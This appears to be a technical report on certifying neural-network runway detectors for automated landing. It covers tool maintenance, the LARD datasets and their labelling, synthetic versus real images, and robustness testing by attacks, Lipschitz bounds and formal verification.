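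Pinning a version means recording the exact version the team used and refusing automatic updates. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the repository's address, the release or commit, the date of the run, the dependencies, the framework version, the settings and any known limitations. They also recommend recording the tool's maintenance status, with the date and the rule used to judge it. The team should also keep a container, a file that holds the complete software environment, so that it can repeat the analysis if the original project goes offline. The team will need most of these details anyway for the data and model records that EASA requires.

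A takeover plan is easier to carry out than it was a few years ago, because an AI coding agent can do much of the routine work of moving a library to a new framework. However, the ported version may run without errors but give slightly different numbers. The team should save the old version's results on a few hundred runway images before starting, then explain every difference in the new version's results.

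### The procedure applied to Puncc and Xplique

Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux presented Puncc, DEEL's uncertainty library, in a 2023 paper. Puncc's repository has tutorials for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two frameworks most researchers use to build networks. The library also includes a method for object detectors, which suits the first network of the landing system. It requires a Python version above 3.9.

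The current release of *Puncc* is 0.9.3. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means that the developers may still change how other programs call the library, so the team should pin the version. The library's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, shows no provenance record, which would let users verify where the files came from. PyPI also states that it does not audit packages. The team should therefore download the files once, inspect them, and install from its own copy. It can also add PyPI's checksum for each file, a long number that changes if anyone alters the contents, to the project records.

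Puncc would be fairly easy to take over, because its compressed source is only 69 kilobytes and one engineer could read all of it. DEEL supports the library, so the team should ask what will happen to it after 2027. Confiance.ai, which lists Puncc in its catalogue, might take it on. MAPIE is an obvious replacement and has a published plan of new features for 2026. But its version 1 changed the API substantially, so a team using an older version would have to adapt its code before upgrading.

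Xplique, DEEL's explanation library, is a harder choice. piwheels' *Xplique* lists 24 releases from June 2021 to October 2024, then none for sixteen months until three appeared in February 2026. An engineer who looked on 21 January 2026, the date of the repository study, might have concluded that DEEL had dropped the library, but version 1.5.0 came out twenty days later. After a long gap, it is worth writing to the maintainers before rejecting a library.

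Framework support is the larger problem. DEEL wrote Xplique for TensorFlow, and the repository page, deel-ai's *Xplique*, describes PyTorch support as partial. The page also carries a warning about Keras 3, a new version of TensorFlow's interface for building networks. An older copy of the package page, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, advised users to stay on TensorFlow 2.15, released in 2023, or earlier. The engineer should test whether the February releases removed this restriction. The package-tracking site Libraries.io lists eight direct dependencies for one release of *Xplique*, and the team would have to check and pin those too.

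A team with a PyTorch runway detector could reasonably adopt Puncc after running the library's tests and checking who has committed code recently. Before adopting Xplique, the team should try the explanation methods it needs on its own detector. If those methods fail, the team could try Captum, which was written for PyTorch from the start and should go through the same checks.

### What is known about use in industry

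Most research on how companies use such tools concerns fairness and interpretability rather than safety-critical engineering. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that before 2022 few practitioners knew the open toolkits well, but that studies since 2023 describe people who use them in daily work, for example to audit products, and who adapt them to their own needs.

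These tools are now used more widely, but not always correctly. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well. In one, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists trust plots they did not fully understand and explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In another, Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A robustness team could make the same mistake by running all 74 of ART's attacks and reporting only those that its detector withstood.

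More than 100 of the 161 papers in the review criticize the available tools and guidelines as too general for real projects. Developers of autonomous vehicles, for instance, need tests built around driving scenarios. The same is probably true in aviation, where developers have to turn a general robustness score into a failure rate per landing approach. Because 106 of the papers used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, the review is better evidence of what practitioners say about toolkits than of whether toolkits make products safer.

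McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, eight of whom complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI. Many such tools are free to download, but none of the 15 was a machine-learning engineer, so some may not have known about them. Others may have wanted a tool that assesses a whole system against a regulation, which no library in this field does.

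For safety-critical industries, the evidence comes mainly from the programmes that made the tools. IRT SystemX reports that Naval Group and Valeo have built DQM, a library that measures data quality, into their engineering methods. Renault tried the Confiance.ai tools on a network that inspects welds in vehicle frames. Its quality managers had been reluctant to use the network, especially for critical welds, although earlier work had shown that the approach was feasible. The partners evaluated the network's robustness, explanations and monitoring. Thales described its trial on detecting objects in aerial images as initial steps towards industrial use. No certified product appears in these accounts.

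Stars and download counts don't show how much industry relies on a library. An automated test server may download a library hundreds of times a week, while an aircraft manufacturer may download it once, copy it to an internal server and use it for ten years. Libraries.io lists two public packages that depend on Xplique, but it does not cover companies' private code. Funders still use download counts because they are easy to collect. The European Commission, for example, lists yearly downloads among the indicators for its Open Internet Stack, a collection of open-source components. Yearly figures could show whether interest is growing, but to learn whether engineers rely on a library for safety, a funder would have to ask manufacturers which tools they named in evidence that an authority accepted.

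### Whether research teams should maintain their tools

Many researchers would rather stop at a prototype, and they have a reasonable case. Grants pay them to find new methods, and robustness methods become outdated quickly because other researchers keep finding attacks that defeat existing defences. Keeping an old defence compatible with new frameworks leaves a laboratory less time to find a better one. A manufacturer may also have to rewrite the software under its own quality process before using it in a certification project, so a clear paper and a working example may be enough. Direct transfer can also work well, as DEEL's deliveries to its partners suggest.

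If five manufacturers each rewrite the same method, they duplicate the work and have five chances to introduce errors like those that Orthogonium's tests uncovered. Their results also become hard to compare. A shared library lets them find and fix mistakes together, but it needs long-term maintenance. Aircraft stay in service for decades, far longer than the median robustness tool stays in development, so manufacturers cannot count on the original researchers to answer questions later.

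Maintenance also includes documentation and training. Deng and colleagues found repeated calls for tools that explain what each measure captures, what it assumes and when it fails. Researchers often leave this work until after publication, when the grant has run out. Users could fund it, as in the European Trustworthy AI Association, or it could receive public money. The EU's Next Generation Internet initiative has mobilised about €190 million since 2018, largely for small businesses and developers working on open source.

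Maintaining everything would be wasteful, since most research code has few users outside the laboratory that wrote it. It seems better to fund a few libraries that several manufacturers want to cite in their safety evidence and let the rest end as prototypes, whose authors should state that maintenance has ended. Owners had formally archived only one of the 23 robustness tools that were no longer active in January 2026. Anyone considering the other 22 has to guess from the commit dates whether a bug report will get an answer.

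## Choosing or building a dataset

Flaws in the images carry over into the results of whichever library the engineer picks. A team building a runway detector can start from open data instead of hiring an aircraft. Before relying on that data, the team must check how much of the ODD the images cover, how accurate the labels are, and whether a company may legally use the data. LARD is the best documented of the open runway datasets, and its two versions illustrate most of the problems in these areas.

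### The first version of LARD

Ducoffe and colleagues built the LARD dataset in 2023 because they could find no public images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. They rendered most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which shows satellite photographs from any chosen viewpoint. The training set in their paper has 14,433 images of 32 runways, about 450 per runway. The version they later put in a public repository has over 17,000 rendered images and more than 1,800 labelled frames from videos of real landings.

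The viewpoints come from a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position as a distance, a sideways angle and a vertical angle. The other three are yaw (how far the nose points left or right), pitch (how far it points up or down) and roll (how far the wings tilt). The cone reaches about 5.6 kilometres from the painted marks that pilots aim for, and 4° to either side of the centreline. In each image, the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, and the rendered images show that runway fully visible in clear daylight.

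Labelling costs very little in this scheme. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners once. For every image, the program then computes

image position = K · [R | t] · corner position

and divides by the corner's depth to get pixels. R and t describe the camera's orientation and position, and K its field of view and resolution. One set of corners can label thousands of images.

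### Turning an ODD into data requirements

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), Cappi, Cohen and colleagues used LARD to work through a step that EASA leaves to the applicant. They began with the approach cone and narrowed it as they met practical limits. A detector alone can hardly tell which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use, so they allowed only one runway in the cone. Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic nights, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. They note that the system engineers must agree to such restrictions. Otherwise the aircraft's designers may assume that the detector works at dusk, although it was trained only for clear daylight.

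The next step is to describe the ODD in terms of images. Geometry determines where a runway can appear in the picture and how large it can be. Experts then list the features a person would use to recognise it. The four-sided shape and the painted markings are essential. Tyre marks and the control tower can help, but the detector must still work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should make no difference, so the dataset needs runways among green fields, snow and desert. Cars and a central divider suggest a motorway.

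From this description they derived four data quality requirements and checked them on LARD.

| Requirement | What it demands | What they checked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Images come from a source that fits the purpose | A real landing image beside rendered copies | Whether rendered images can stand in for real ones |
| Completeness | Images cover the whole ODD | Aircraft positions in the cone, and airports on a world map | Rare combinations of conditions |
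| Representativeness | Each parameter covers its range and follows a specified distribution | Runway position, shape, size and distance in the training and test sets | Whether either set resembles real flights |
| Accuracy | Labels match the true runway | Labels computed by projection | Errors in the corner coordinates |

The checks found some faults in the dataset. It had few images in which the runway looks large, so a detector might do worse close to the ground. In the real videos, the runway sat towards the bottom right, probably because of where the camera was in the cockpit. But to check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed already reflected the ODD. This comparison can miss problems, because two sets from the same generator can match even if both differ from what an airliner's camera records.

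*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) defines an aviation operational design domain by the kinds of data a model can receive in operation, whereas carmakers usually build theirs from driving scenarios.

### The second version of LARD

Bougacha and colleagues presented LARD 2 in a 2026 conference paper. Its approach cone limits distance, roll and sideways angle (3° from the centreline). It also limits the vertical angle, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold, to between 1.8° and 5.2°. Pitch ranges from 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up. The aircraft may yaw by up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2,500 metres.

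The first version covered only airports with one runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. For the second, the researchers took the 300 busiest airports and removed those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with close to 980 runways, counting each landing direction separately. They drew ten random viewpoints per runway in each of three distance segments and rendered each scene in three virtual globes based on satellite photographs (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator).

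Of the nearly 150,000 images planned, about 110,000 survived quality control. Some viewpoints were inside a hillside, and some runways had missing markings or a rippled surface. The discarded images probably came disproportionately from airports among hills and places with poor satellite coverage, where detection may also be harder. A team should compare the discarded scenes with its ODD before calling the dataset complete.

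Half the airports, chosen at random, supply the training images and the other half supply the test images, which keeps the two sets independent. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses LARD to study monitoring in flight, splitting the images at random would not keep the sets independent because images of the same runway are too similar. Teams that need a validation set should set aside some of the training airports for it.

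### Correcting the runway coordinates

The researchers started from OurAirports, an open database of the world's runways. Its runway corner positions are usually a few metres off. Positions also differ between the five image sources, because they fit photographs to the ground differently and use different terrain heights.

A few metres matter more than one might expect. Benchmarks measure the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a label places a 45-metre-wide runway three metres too far to the left. Seen from straight ahead, even a perfect box then has an overlap of only

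(45 − 3) / (45 + 3) = 0.875

with the label, so any test that demands 0.9 counts it as wrong. The effect on the corners grows as the aircraft descends. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, three metres is less than half a pixel from 6,000 metres away but more than nine pixels from 280 metres. A network trained on such labels learns to put the corner beside the painted edge, and the geometric stage converts this into an error of about three metres in the aircraft's position.

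Bougacha and colleagues correct the coordinates separately for each source, in four steps:

1. They place a virtual camera at a fixed height above each threshold, facing straight down and aligned with the runway, and save the image.
2. A person reviews the images and discards runways that are not visible or lack the threshold stripes.
3. A detector draws a box around the stripes, and the bottom corners of this box mark the end of the runway. The researchers trained this detector on 500 hand-labelled images.
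4. A program converts the two corner pixels back into latitude and longitude, using the known position of the camera.

The labels for the runway detector depend on a second neural network. The researchers call the results highly accurate but give no error in metres. A team could measure the error by marking a few hundred corners by hand in the same images and comparing them with the computed ones.

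### Borderline runways and the e-mAP score

At an airport with several runways, LARD 2 marks a runway as "In ODD", meaning the detector should find it, if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone. If an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart, the other runway lies 2.9° to the side from 6,000 metres away, just within the 3° limit. From 5,000 metres it lies 3.4° to the side and is no longer a target, though it looks almost the same. A slight difference in position between two image sources could also change a runway's label.

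The researchers therefore added an "Extended ODD" band for runways where some parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. In the example, the second runway remains in this band until the aircraft is about 2,850 metres away.

The runway detectors were scored with an adapted form of mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for object detection, on which a perfect detector scores 1. In the version called mAP50, a predicted box is correct if its overlap with a labelled box is at least 0.5. A program ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence, then averages the share that are correct as it moves down the list and finds more of the runways.

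Ordinary mAP on the In ODD runways treats a box around a borderline runway as a false alarm. The extended score, e-mAP, avoids this:

e-mAP = max over J ⊆ B of mAP(I ∪ J)

I is the set of runways inside the ODD, B is the set of borderline runways, and J is any subset of B. After the detector has run, the calculation counts as targets whichever borderline runways give the detector the highest score.

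The researchers trained two detectors that differed only in their training targets.

| Training targets | mAP50, inside the ODD | mAP50, with all borderline runways | e-mAP50 | Borderline runways found, of 8,178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.965 | 4,632 (57%) |
| Inside the ODD and borderline | 0.870 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 7,808 (95%) |

The researchers attribute the drop from 0.967 to 0.870 to the borderline runways that the second detector found, which count as false alarms in that column. The drop does not mean that this detector missed more runways inside the ODD. Which detector is better depends on how the system uses the boxes. If a later stage chooses the runway from the flight plan, extra boxes do little harm. If the system follows the most confident box, an extra box could lead it to the wrong runway.

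The e-mAP column does not help with this choice. One detector missed 3,546 borderline runways and the other 370, yet their scores are almost equal, because the calculation can leave out any runway that a detector missed. Nor would the score drop if a detector found the neighbouring runway in one frame and lost it in the next. The score is reasonable for comparing detectors within the ODD when the boundary is blurred, but it cannot support claims about performance at the boundary.

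The published figures also conflict with the definition. J may be empty, so e-mAP can never be lower than mAP inside the ODD, but for the first detector the paper gives an e-mAP of 0.9654 and an mAP of 0.9671. This is probably because the program did not search for the best selection. The reported total of 58,242 target runways is exactly the 53,610 inside the ODD plus all 4,632 borderline ones that the detector found. Including those it found with low confidence can lower the average.

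A high mAP50 is also weak evidence that the box hardly ever cuts off part of the runway, which is the claim the safety analysis needs. A box that contains only half the runway can reach an overlap of 0.5 and count as correct, whereas Cappi and colleagues require the box to contain the complete runway with a margin on every side. When the required overlap rises to 0.75, the first detector's score falls from 0.967 to 0.812. Small runways probably explain part of this. From 6,000 metres, a 45-metre runway is under seven pixels wide, and shifting the box sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap to about 0.74. An authority would learn more from counts of missed runways, cut-off corners and false boxes in each distance segment, at the confidence threshold the aircraft will use.

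### Training on one source and testing on another

Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings: five on one image source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. They tested each detector on images from every source.

The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had learned features of that simulator's runway models and textures. The detector trained on ArcGIS images worked reasonably well on Bing Maps images, and vice versa, since both sources lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Google Earth Studio, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite images, produced the best single-source detector. The detector trained on all five sources scored highest on average.

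This is good evidence against training on one simulator, but weaker evidence that variety alone caused the improvement, because the detector trained on all five sources also had several times as many training images. Separating the effect of variety from that of dataset size would require training on a mixed set no larger than one of the single-source sets. The test images were also all rendered, so the experiment did not test how any of the eleven detectors would perform on real camera images.

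### Other open datasets

Two other runway datasets come mainly from X-Plane. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) outlined the runway, threshold stripes and aiming marks separately in *BARS*. To save time, they labelled all three in one image of each runway, then used the fixed proportions between them to fill in the labels in the other images. *VALNet* (2024) introduced the Runway Landing Dataset (RLD), which covers entire landings and includes fog.

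For cars, Ducoffe and colleagues cite A2D2, which Audi released in 2020, as an example of the data that aviation lacks.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Places | Source | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD 1 | Over 17,000 rendered, over 1,800 real | Single-runway airports | Google Earth Studio and landing videos | Clear daylight, with some harder real cases | Runway corners |
| LARD 2 | About 110,000 | 260 airports | Three virtual globes and two simulators | Clear daylight | Runway corners, with ODD status |
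| BARS | 10,256 | About 40 airports | X-Plane | Day, cloud and night, but no fog | Outlines of runway and markings |
| RLD | 12,239 | 30 airports | Mostly X-Plane 11, some videos | Sun, cloud, fog and night | Runway outlines |
| A2D2 | 41,277 | German roads | Cameras and laser scanners on a car | Real driving | Outlines of road users and surroundings |

BARS and RLD suit a team that needs outlines or wants a first look at night performance, but their test scores are somewhat suspect. RLD's 9,791 training, 1,223 validation and 1,225 test images are almost exactly 80%, 10% and 10%, which suggests that its creators split the data by image rather than by airport. If so, the test set includes runways that also appear in the training set. *Methods and Results*, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, reports an mAP50 of 0.92 for a network trained and tested on the two datasets together.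 Adding the special modules from *VALNet* did not improve results significantly, and the students thought this might be because the data had too few complex scenes.

A2D2 shows how much easier it is to collect data on the road. Audi could fit sensors to a car and drive it around, and it published the results under a licence that permits commercial use. But the real images come from a few regions of Germany, which do not represent all the places where a car sold worldwide will be driven, and the release does not define an ODD that anyone could use to measure the gaps. LARD, by contrast, has a precise ODD but hardly any real images.

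### From an open benchmark to a certifiable dataset

**Representativeness.** LARD 2 draws each parameter uniformly within its range, so only a tenth of the viewpoints lie within 0.3° of the centreline, where airliners spend most of a normal approach. Uniform sampling is a sensible way to cover the ODD, but an average over the dataset is not the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, a team would weight the results:

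failure rate in service = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the failure rate in one part of the ODD and w₁ is the share of real flight time spent there. Suppose a detector fails on 2% of steeply banked images and 0.1% of the rest. If half the dataset is steeply banked, its average failure rate on the dataset is 1.05%. If steep banks make up 1% of real flight time, its failure rate in service is about 0.12%. The LARD generator accepts recorded flight paths, so a team could use the positions that aircraft broadcast to set the weights or the viewpoints.

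The number of airports in the test set also limits what a team can claim. According to Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, the company's airliners use nearly 4,000 airports. LARD 2 has about 130 in its test half. Even if these were a random sample and the detector worked perfectly at all of them, a team could state with 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than 2.3% of airports, or about 90 of the 4,000. More images of the same 130 airports would not improve this figure. The sample is also not random. It contains only busy airports with good satellite imagery, so a team whose ODD includes small regional airports needs images of those too.

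**Night and bad weather.** LARD 2 covers only clear daylight because some of its five sources cannot render anything else, and the researchers wanted to compare all five. They plan to use the two simulators to make further datasets with clouds, night and seasonal changes. Until then, evidence from LARD 2 supports using a system only in clear daylight, so the crew would have to switch it off at dusk or in rain.

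**Licences.** DEEL's download page, *LARD_V2*, offers the dataset under the permissive MIT licence, but DEEL cannot grant rights that belong to the owners of the imagery. Google's mapping terms for customers in the European Economic Area forbid them to use its map content to train, test or validate AI models. Google (2025) also prohibits users of Google Earth from downloading its content in bulk, redistributing it, or using it with other companies' products in connection with autonomous vehicle control. For Earth Studio, Google's *Attribution* requires a visible credit on every image, but LARD 1's creators expect users to crop off the strip containing it before training. LARD 1's creators obtained the landing videos for academic use.

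Neither LARD paper discusses Google's terms. DEEL may have permission, and some terms may not apply to the service or date involved. A manufacturer would still need a written answer from the owners before building a product on these images. The trained LARD 2 detectors are under a stricter licence, the AGPL, which has source-sharing terms like those of EXPLib's licence.

**Provenance.** LARD 2 records the source, scenario and camera position of every image, which is more than many datasets do. An auditor would also ask when the satellite took the photograph and how the provider altered it. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts its satellite images, and that this might introduce biases. DEEL's project page, *LARD dataset*, lists the tools for X-Plane and the three virtual globes as under construction, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the whole process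 with DEEL's own software. Rendering the same scene again may also give a different picture after the provider updates its imagery, so a team should archive the exact images it used.

**Independent labelling.** The same program labels LARD 2's training and test images. If it places every corner two metres too far to the left, the detector learns the same error and the test doesn't detect it. Only labels from a separate method can expose such an error. A second team could mark a sample of the test images by hand without seeing the computed corners, and the developers would then have to explain each disagreement. The accuracy requirement in EASA's data objectives is hard to meet without such a check.

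LARD is still useful for research. Other groups have used it to test explanation methods and conformal prediction, for example. A manufacturer can also use it to compare designs and rehearse its data process before paying for flights.

### Whether synthetic images can replace real ones

Bougacha and colleagues cite an earlier finding by de Frutos Carro and colleagues that simulated data alone is inadequate for training and validating navigation systems at complex airports. The best direct test on runways, *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to simulated data. The researchers had access to a private Airbus collection of real images from a camera-equipped aircraft. They trained one runway detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and another on 10,000 X-Plane 12 images from 199 airports. They then tested both on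 200 real daytime images from eight airports absent from both training sets.

Detectors trained on real and simulated images performed about equally well, with average precisions of 58.6 and 59.0 out of 100. Training on both gave 65.3. On real night images, the detector trained on real daytime images scored only 15.2, while one trained on a simulated set that was half night scenes scored 43.2, with no real night images in its training. The best method, which also trained the network to represent real and simulated runways similarly, scored 43.8 at night and 67.5 by day.

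This does not contradict the failure of the X-Plane detector in LARD 2, because that detector failed on pictures rendered by other software, whereas Chigot and colleagues tested on photographs. A detector can struggle with flat satellite textures and still recognise a real runway. Chigot and colleagues also started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which they suggest may have helped it move from simulation to reality. The equal daytime scores do not show that a simulated image is as useful as a real one, since the simulated set had ten times as many images and airports. A gap of 0.4 points is not meaningful with only eight test airports.

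There is a strong case for training on synthetic images. They are inexpensive to produce and include scenes that would be dangerous to fly, and a good test should reveal any problems they cause in the network. Their labels can also be better than those of real images. Chigot and colleagues labelled the real images automatically from GPS positions, and they warn that poor calibration and clouds hiding the runway can cause errors.

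Testing is different because a rendered test set measures how well the detector works in the simulator. In their description of the coming ED-324 standard, Cappi and colleagues write that applicants should demonstrate the quality of at least the test set, even for low-criticality uses. A team with money for only a few thousand real images should therefore put most of them in the test set. The team will still need rendered tests for conditions too rare or dangerous to fly, and must give the authority a reason to trust the results.

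To test the simulator, the team could fly some approaches with a camera, record the aircraft's exact position, and render the same views in the simulator. They could then compare the detector's errors pair by pair, because equal failure rates would not be enough. If the detector missed 20 runways in each set but they were different runways, the simulator would be reproducing the number of failures without their causes, and there would be little reason to trust its results for fog or snow.

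## Measuring and proving robustness

Even a carefully chosen test set measures a detector only on the images it contains. Robustness tools also examine altered versions of those images. An attack searches for an alteration that makes the network fail. A Lipschitz-bounded network comes with a guarantee because its design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Formal verification tries to prove that no alteration within a stated range changes an already trained network's answer.

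Attacks, verifiers and Lipschitz guarantees all need a measure of how large a change to an image is. Attacks and verifiers usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value. Lipschitz guarantees usually limit the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If every pixel gets one grey level brighter, the largest change is still one level, but the Euclidean length is hundreds of times greater than if only one pixel had changed.

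### Attack and corruption testing

The simplest test adds ordinary damage to the images, such as noise, blur or lower contrast, and counts how many runways the detector still finds. Foolbox includes several such corruptions. An engineer can increase the damage in steps to see where performance starts to fall. The result is an average over random damage, so it is a poor guide to the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that worst-case changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

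The standard way to search for the worst case is the projected gradient attack, usually known as PGD. On a runway detector it works as follows:

1. The engineer sets a limit ε on the change to any pixel value, for example two grey levels out of 255. The engineer also chooses a loss, a number that grows as the predicted box moves away from the true runway.
2. The program adds random noise within the limit to the original image.
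3. It runs the detector and computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each pixel value. Training uses the same calculation, but for weights instead of pixels.
4. It moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. It projects the image back into the permitted range, so any value that has drifted more than ε from the original returns to the limit.
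6. It repeats steps 3 to 5, often 20 to 100 times, then starts again from different noise.

In symbols, each repetition computes

x_new = Π(x + α · sign(∇loss(x)))

where α is the step size, ∇loss is the gradient and Π is the projection.

The libraries ART and Foolbox both include PGD and many variants of it. AutoAttack combines four attacks that cover different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one alters random square patches without using gradients. AutoAttack works only on classifiers, but ART can also attack some object detectors, so ART is the better starting point for the first landing network.

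An attack that finds an image on which the detector fails is conclusive, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the detector is robust, because the search may have gone the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient of the loss. If the loss is almost flat around the starting image, the gradient gives no useful direction, even when a failure lies just beyond the flat area. Brau and colleagues note that some defences withstood the known attacks but later failed against attacks that were merely better tuned.

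The makers of the SoundnessBench benchmark hid failures where PGD is unlikely to find them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, an entry that runs PGD and then attempts a quick proof. SuperSimple found no failures in the benchmark's 60 problems, while the competition's winner found 45. PGD did much better on ordinary networks. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 failures and the winner found 1,182. Attacks are therefore worth running early, because they expose most faults with little computation, but surviving them should not be reported as proof of robustness.

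Raising the limit on pixel changes to 255 grey levels exposes many badly configured attacks. At that limit, an attack can turn the picture into anything, including a blank field, so an attack that fails on any image is faulty.

Engineers can also use attacks to improve a network. Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of training images and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered versions. This usually makes the network much harder to attack, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the worst alteration.

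### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Attacks can miss failures because nothing limits how sharply the output might change between the images they try. A Lipschitz constant L provides such a limit:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

If a network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, its output never moves further than its input did. Networks built from standard layers other than attention have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, though usually a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can stretch its input by a factor of 1.5, the bound for the network is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

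DEEL's libraries deel-lip (for TensorFlow) and deel-torchlip (for PyTorch) avoid this by holding each layer's constant at 1. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and its constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any input. The library estimates this value and divides W by it. It then brings the other singular values close to 1 by repeating

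W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

where I is the identity matrix. For example, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one repetition and 0.995 after two. Without this step the layers would shrink most signals, and the differences between the network's scores would shrink too. The libraries also offer an activation function that sorts values into order. Sorting preserves the length of a signal, whereas the usual ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero.

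Brau and colleagues point out that a program can compute the constrained weights once after training and store them, so the finished network usually runs as fast as an ordinary one. They also describe two other ways to constrain layers. One adds a penalty to the training loss, which brings the constants close to 1 but doesn't guarantee it. The other changes the training algorithm so that every update keeps the singular values at 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this second method in *LipNeXt* to train networks with one to two billion weights, whereas most earlier systems had at most 32 million. Attention layers have no Lipschitz constant, so a team that wants these guarantees can't use a standard transformer as its detector.

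### Calculating a certified radius

For a classifier, the constant converts the gap between the two highest scores into a certified radius. Suppose a network scores "runway" higher than "road" by a gap g. An altered image changes the answer only if it closes that gap. The shortest way to do so lowers the top score by g/2 and raises the other by g/2, which moves the output by √((g/2)² + (g/2)²) = g/√2. Since the output moves at most L times as far as the input, the answer cannot change while the alteration is shorter than

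radius = g / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for other measures of distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the gap and the constant alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The formula assumes that L applies to all the scores together. If the last layer limits each score separately, the divisor is 2 instead of √2, and an engineer who still divides by √2 will overstate the radius by 41%.

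With a gap of 0.9 and a constant of 1, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by the same amount d gives a length of d × √150,528, or 388d. The certificate covers values of d up to 0.64/388 = 0.0016, which is about 0.4 of one grey level in 255. This is less than the half level by which a camera that stores whole grey levels can round each value.

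Fog and glare are far outside this radius. Light haze that brightens every value by five grey levels has a length of 7.6, twelve times the radius, and covering it would require a gap of 10.8. Glare changes fewer pixels by larger amounts, but turning just one pixel from mid-grey to white has a length of 0.86, which the certificate does not cover. The detector may still find the runway in haze or glare, but this calculation cannot prove that it will.

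Training can widen the gaps, usually by penalising any training image whose gap is smaller than the desired radius requires. However, a large gap is not evidence of robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on a small photograph. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but an alteration of length 0.07 closed it, while the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

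The landing system's second network outputs corner positions, so it has no scores and no gap. The constant instead limits how far an alteration can move the corners. If the outputs are fractions of the image width and the constant is 1, an alteration of length 0.64 could in principle move a corner by 64% of the width. A useful guarantee would need a constant hundreds of times smaller.

Randomised smoothing can certify an existing classifier without retraining. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The certified radius grows with the amount of noise and the size of the majority. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and running the classifier many times per image is a serious drawback for a camera system that must keep up with an approach.

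### Formal verification of a trained network

A verifier calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a range. In the tiny example network below, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are the changes to two pixels, each at most one grey level up or down.

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 3

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂)

The function max(0, z) is ReLU, and y is the "runway" score minus the "road" score. The network keeps its answer if y stays above 0 for all permitted changes.

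**Intervals.** The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here z₁ is between 1 and 5, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Since z₂ is between −2 and 2, its ReLU output is between 0 and 2. The lowest possible y appears to be 1 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest z₁ with the highest z₂, although no pair of inputs produces both.

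**Linear bounds.** A better method remembers how each quantity depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line ½z₂ + 1. Replacing the ReLU output with this line gives

y ≥ z₁ − (½z₂ + 1) = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ + 2

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, 0, when both inputs are −1. The proof narrowly fails because y must stay above 0.

**Splitting.** The remaining slack comes from approximating ReLU, so the verifier handles negative and positive inputs separately. If z₂ is negative, its ReLU output is 0 and y = z₁. If z₂ is positive, y = z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂ + 3. In both cases y is at least 1, which proves that the answer cannot change.

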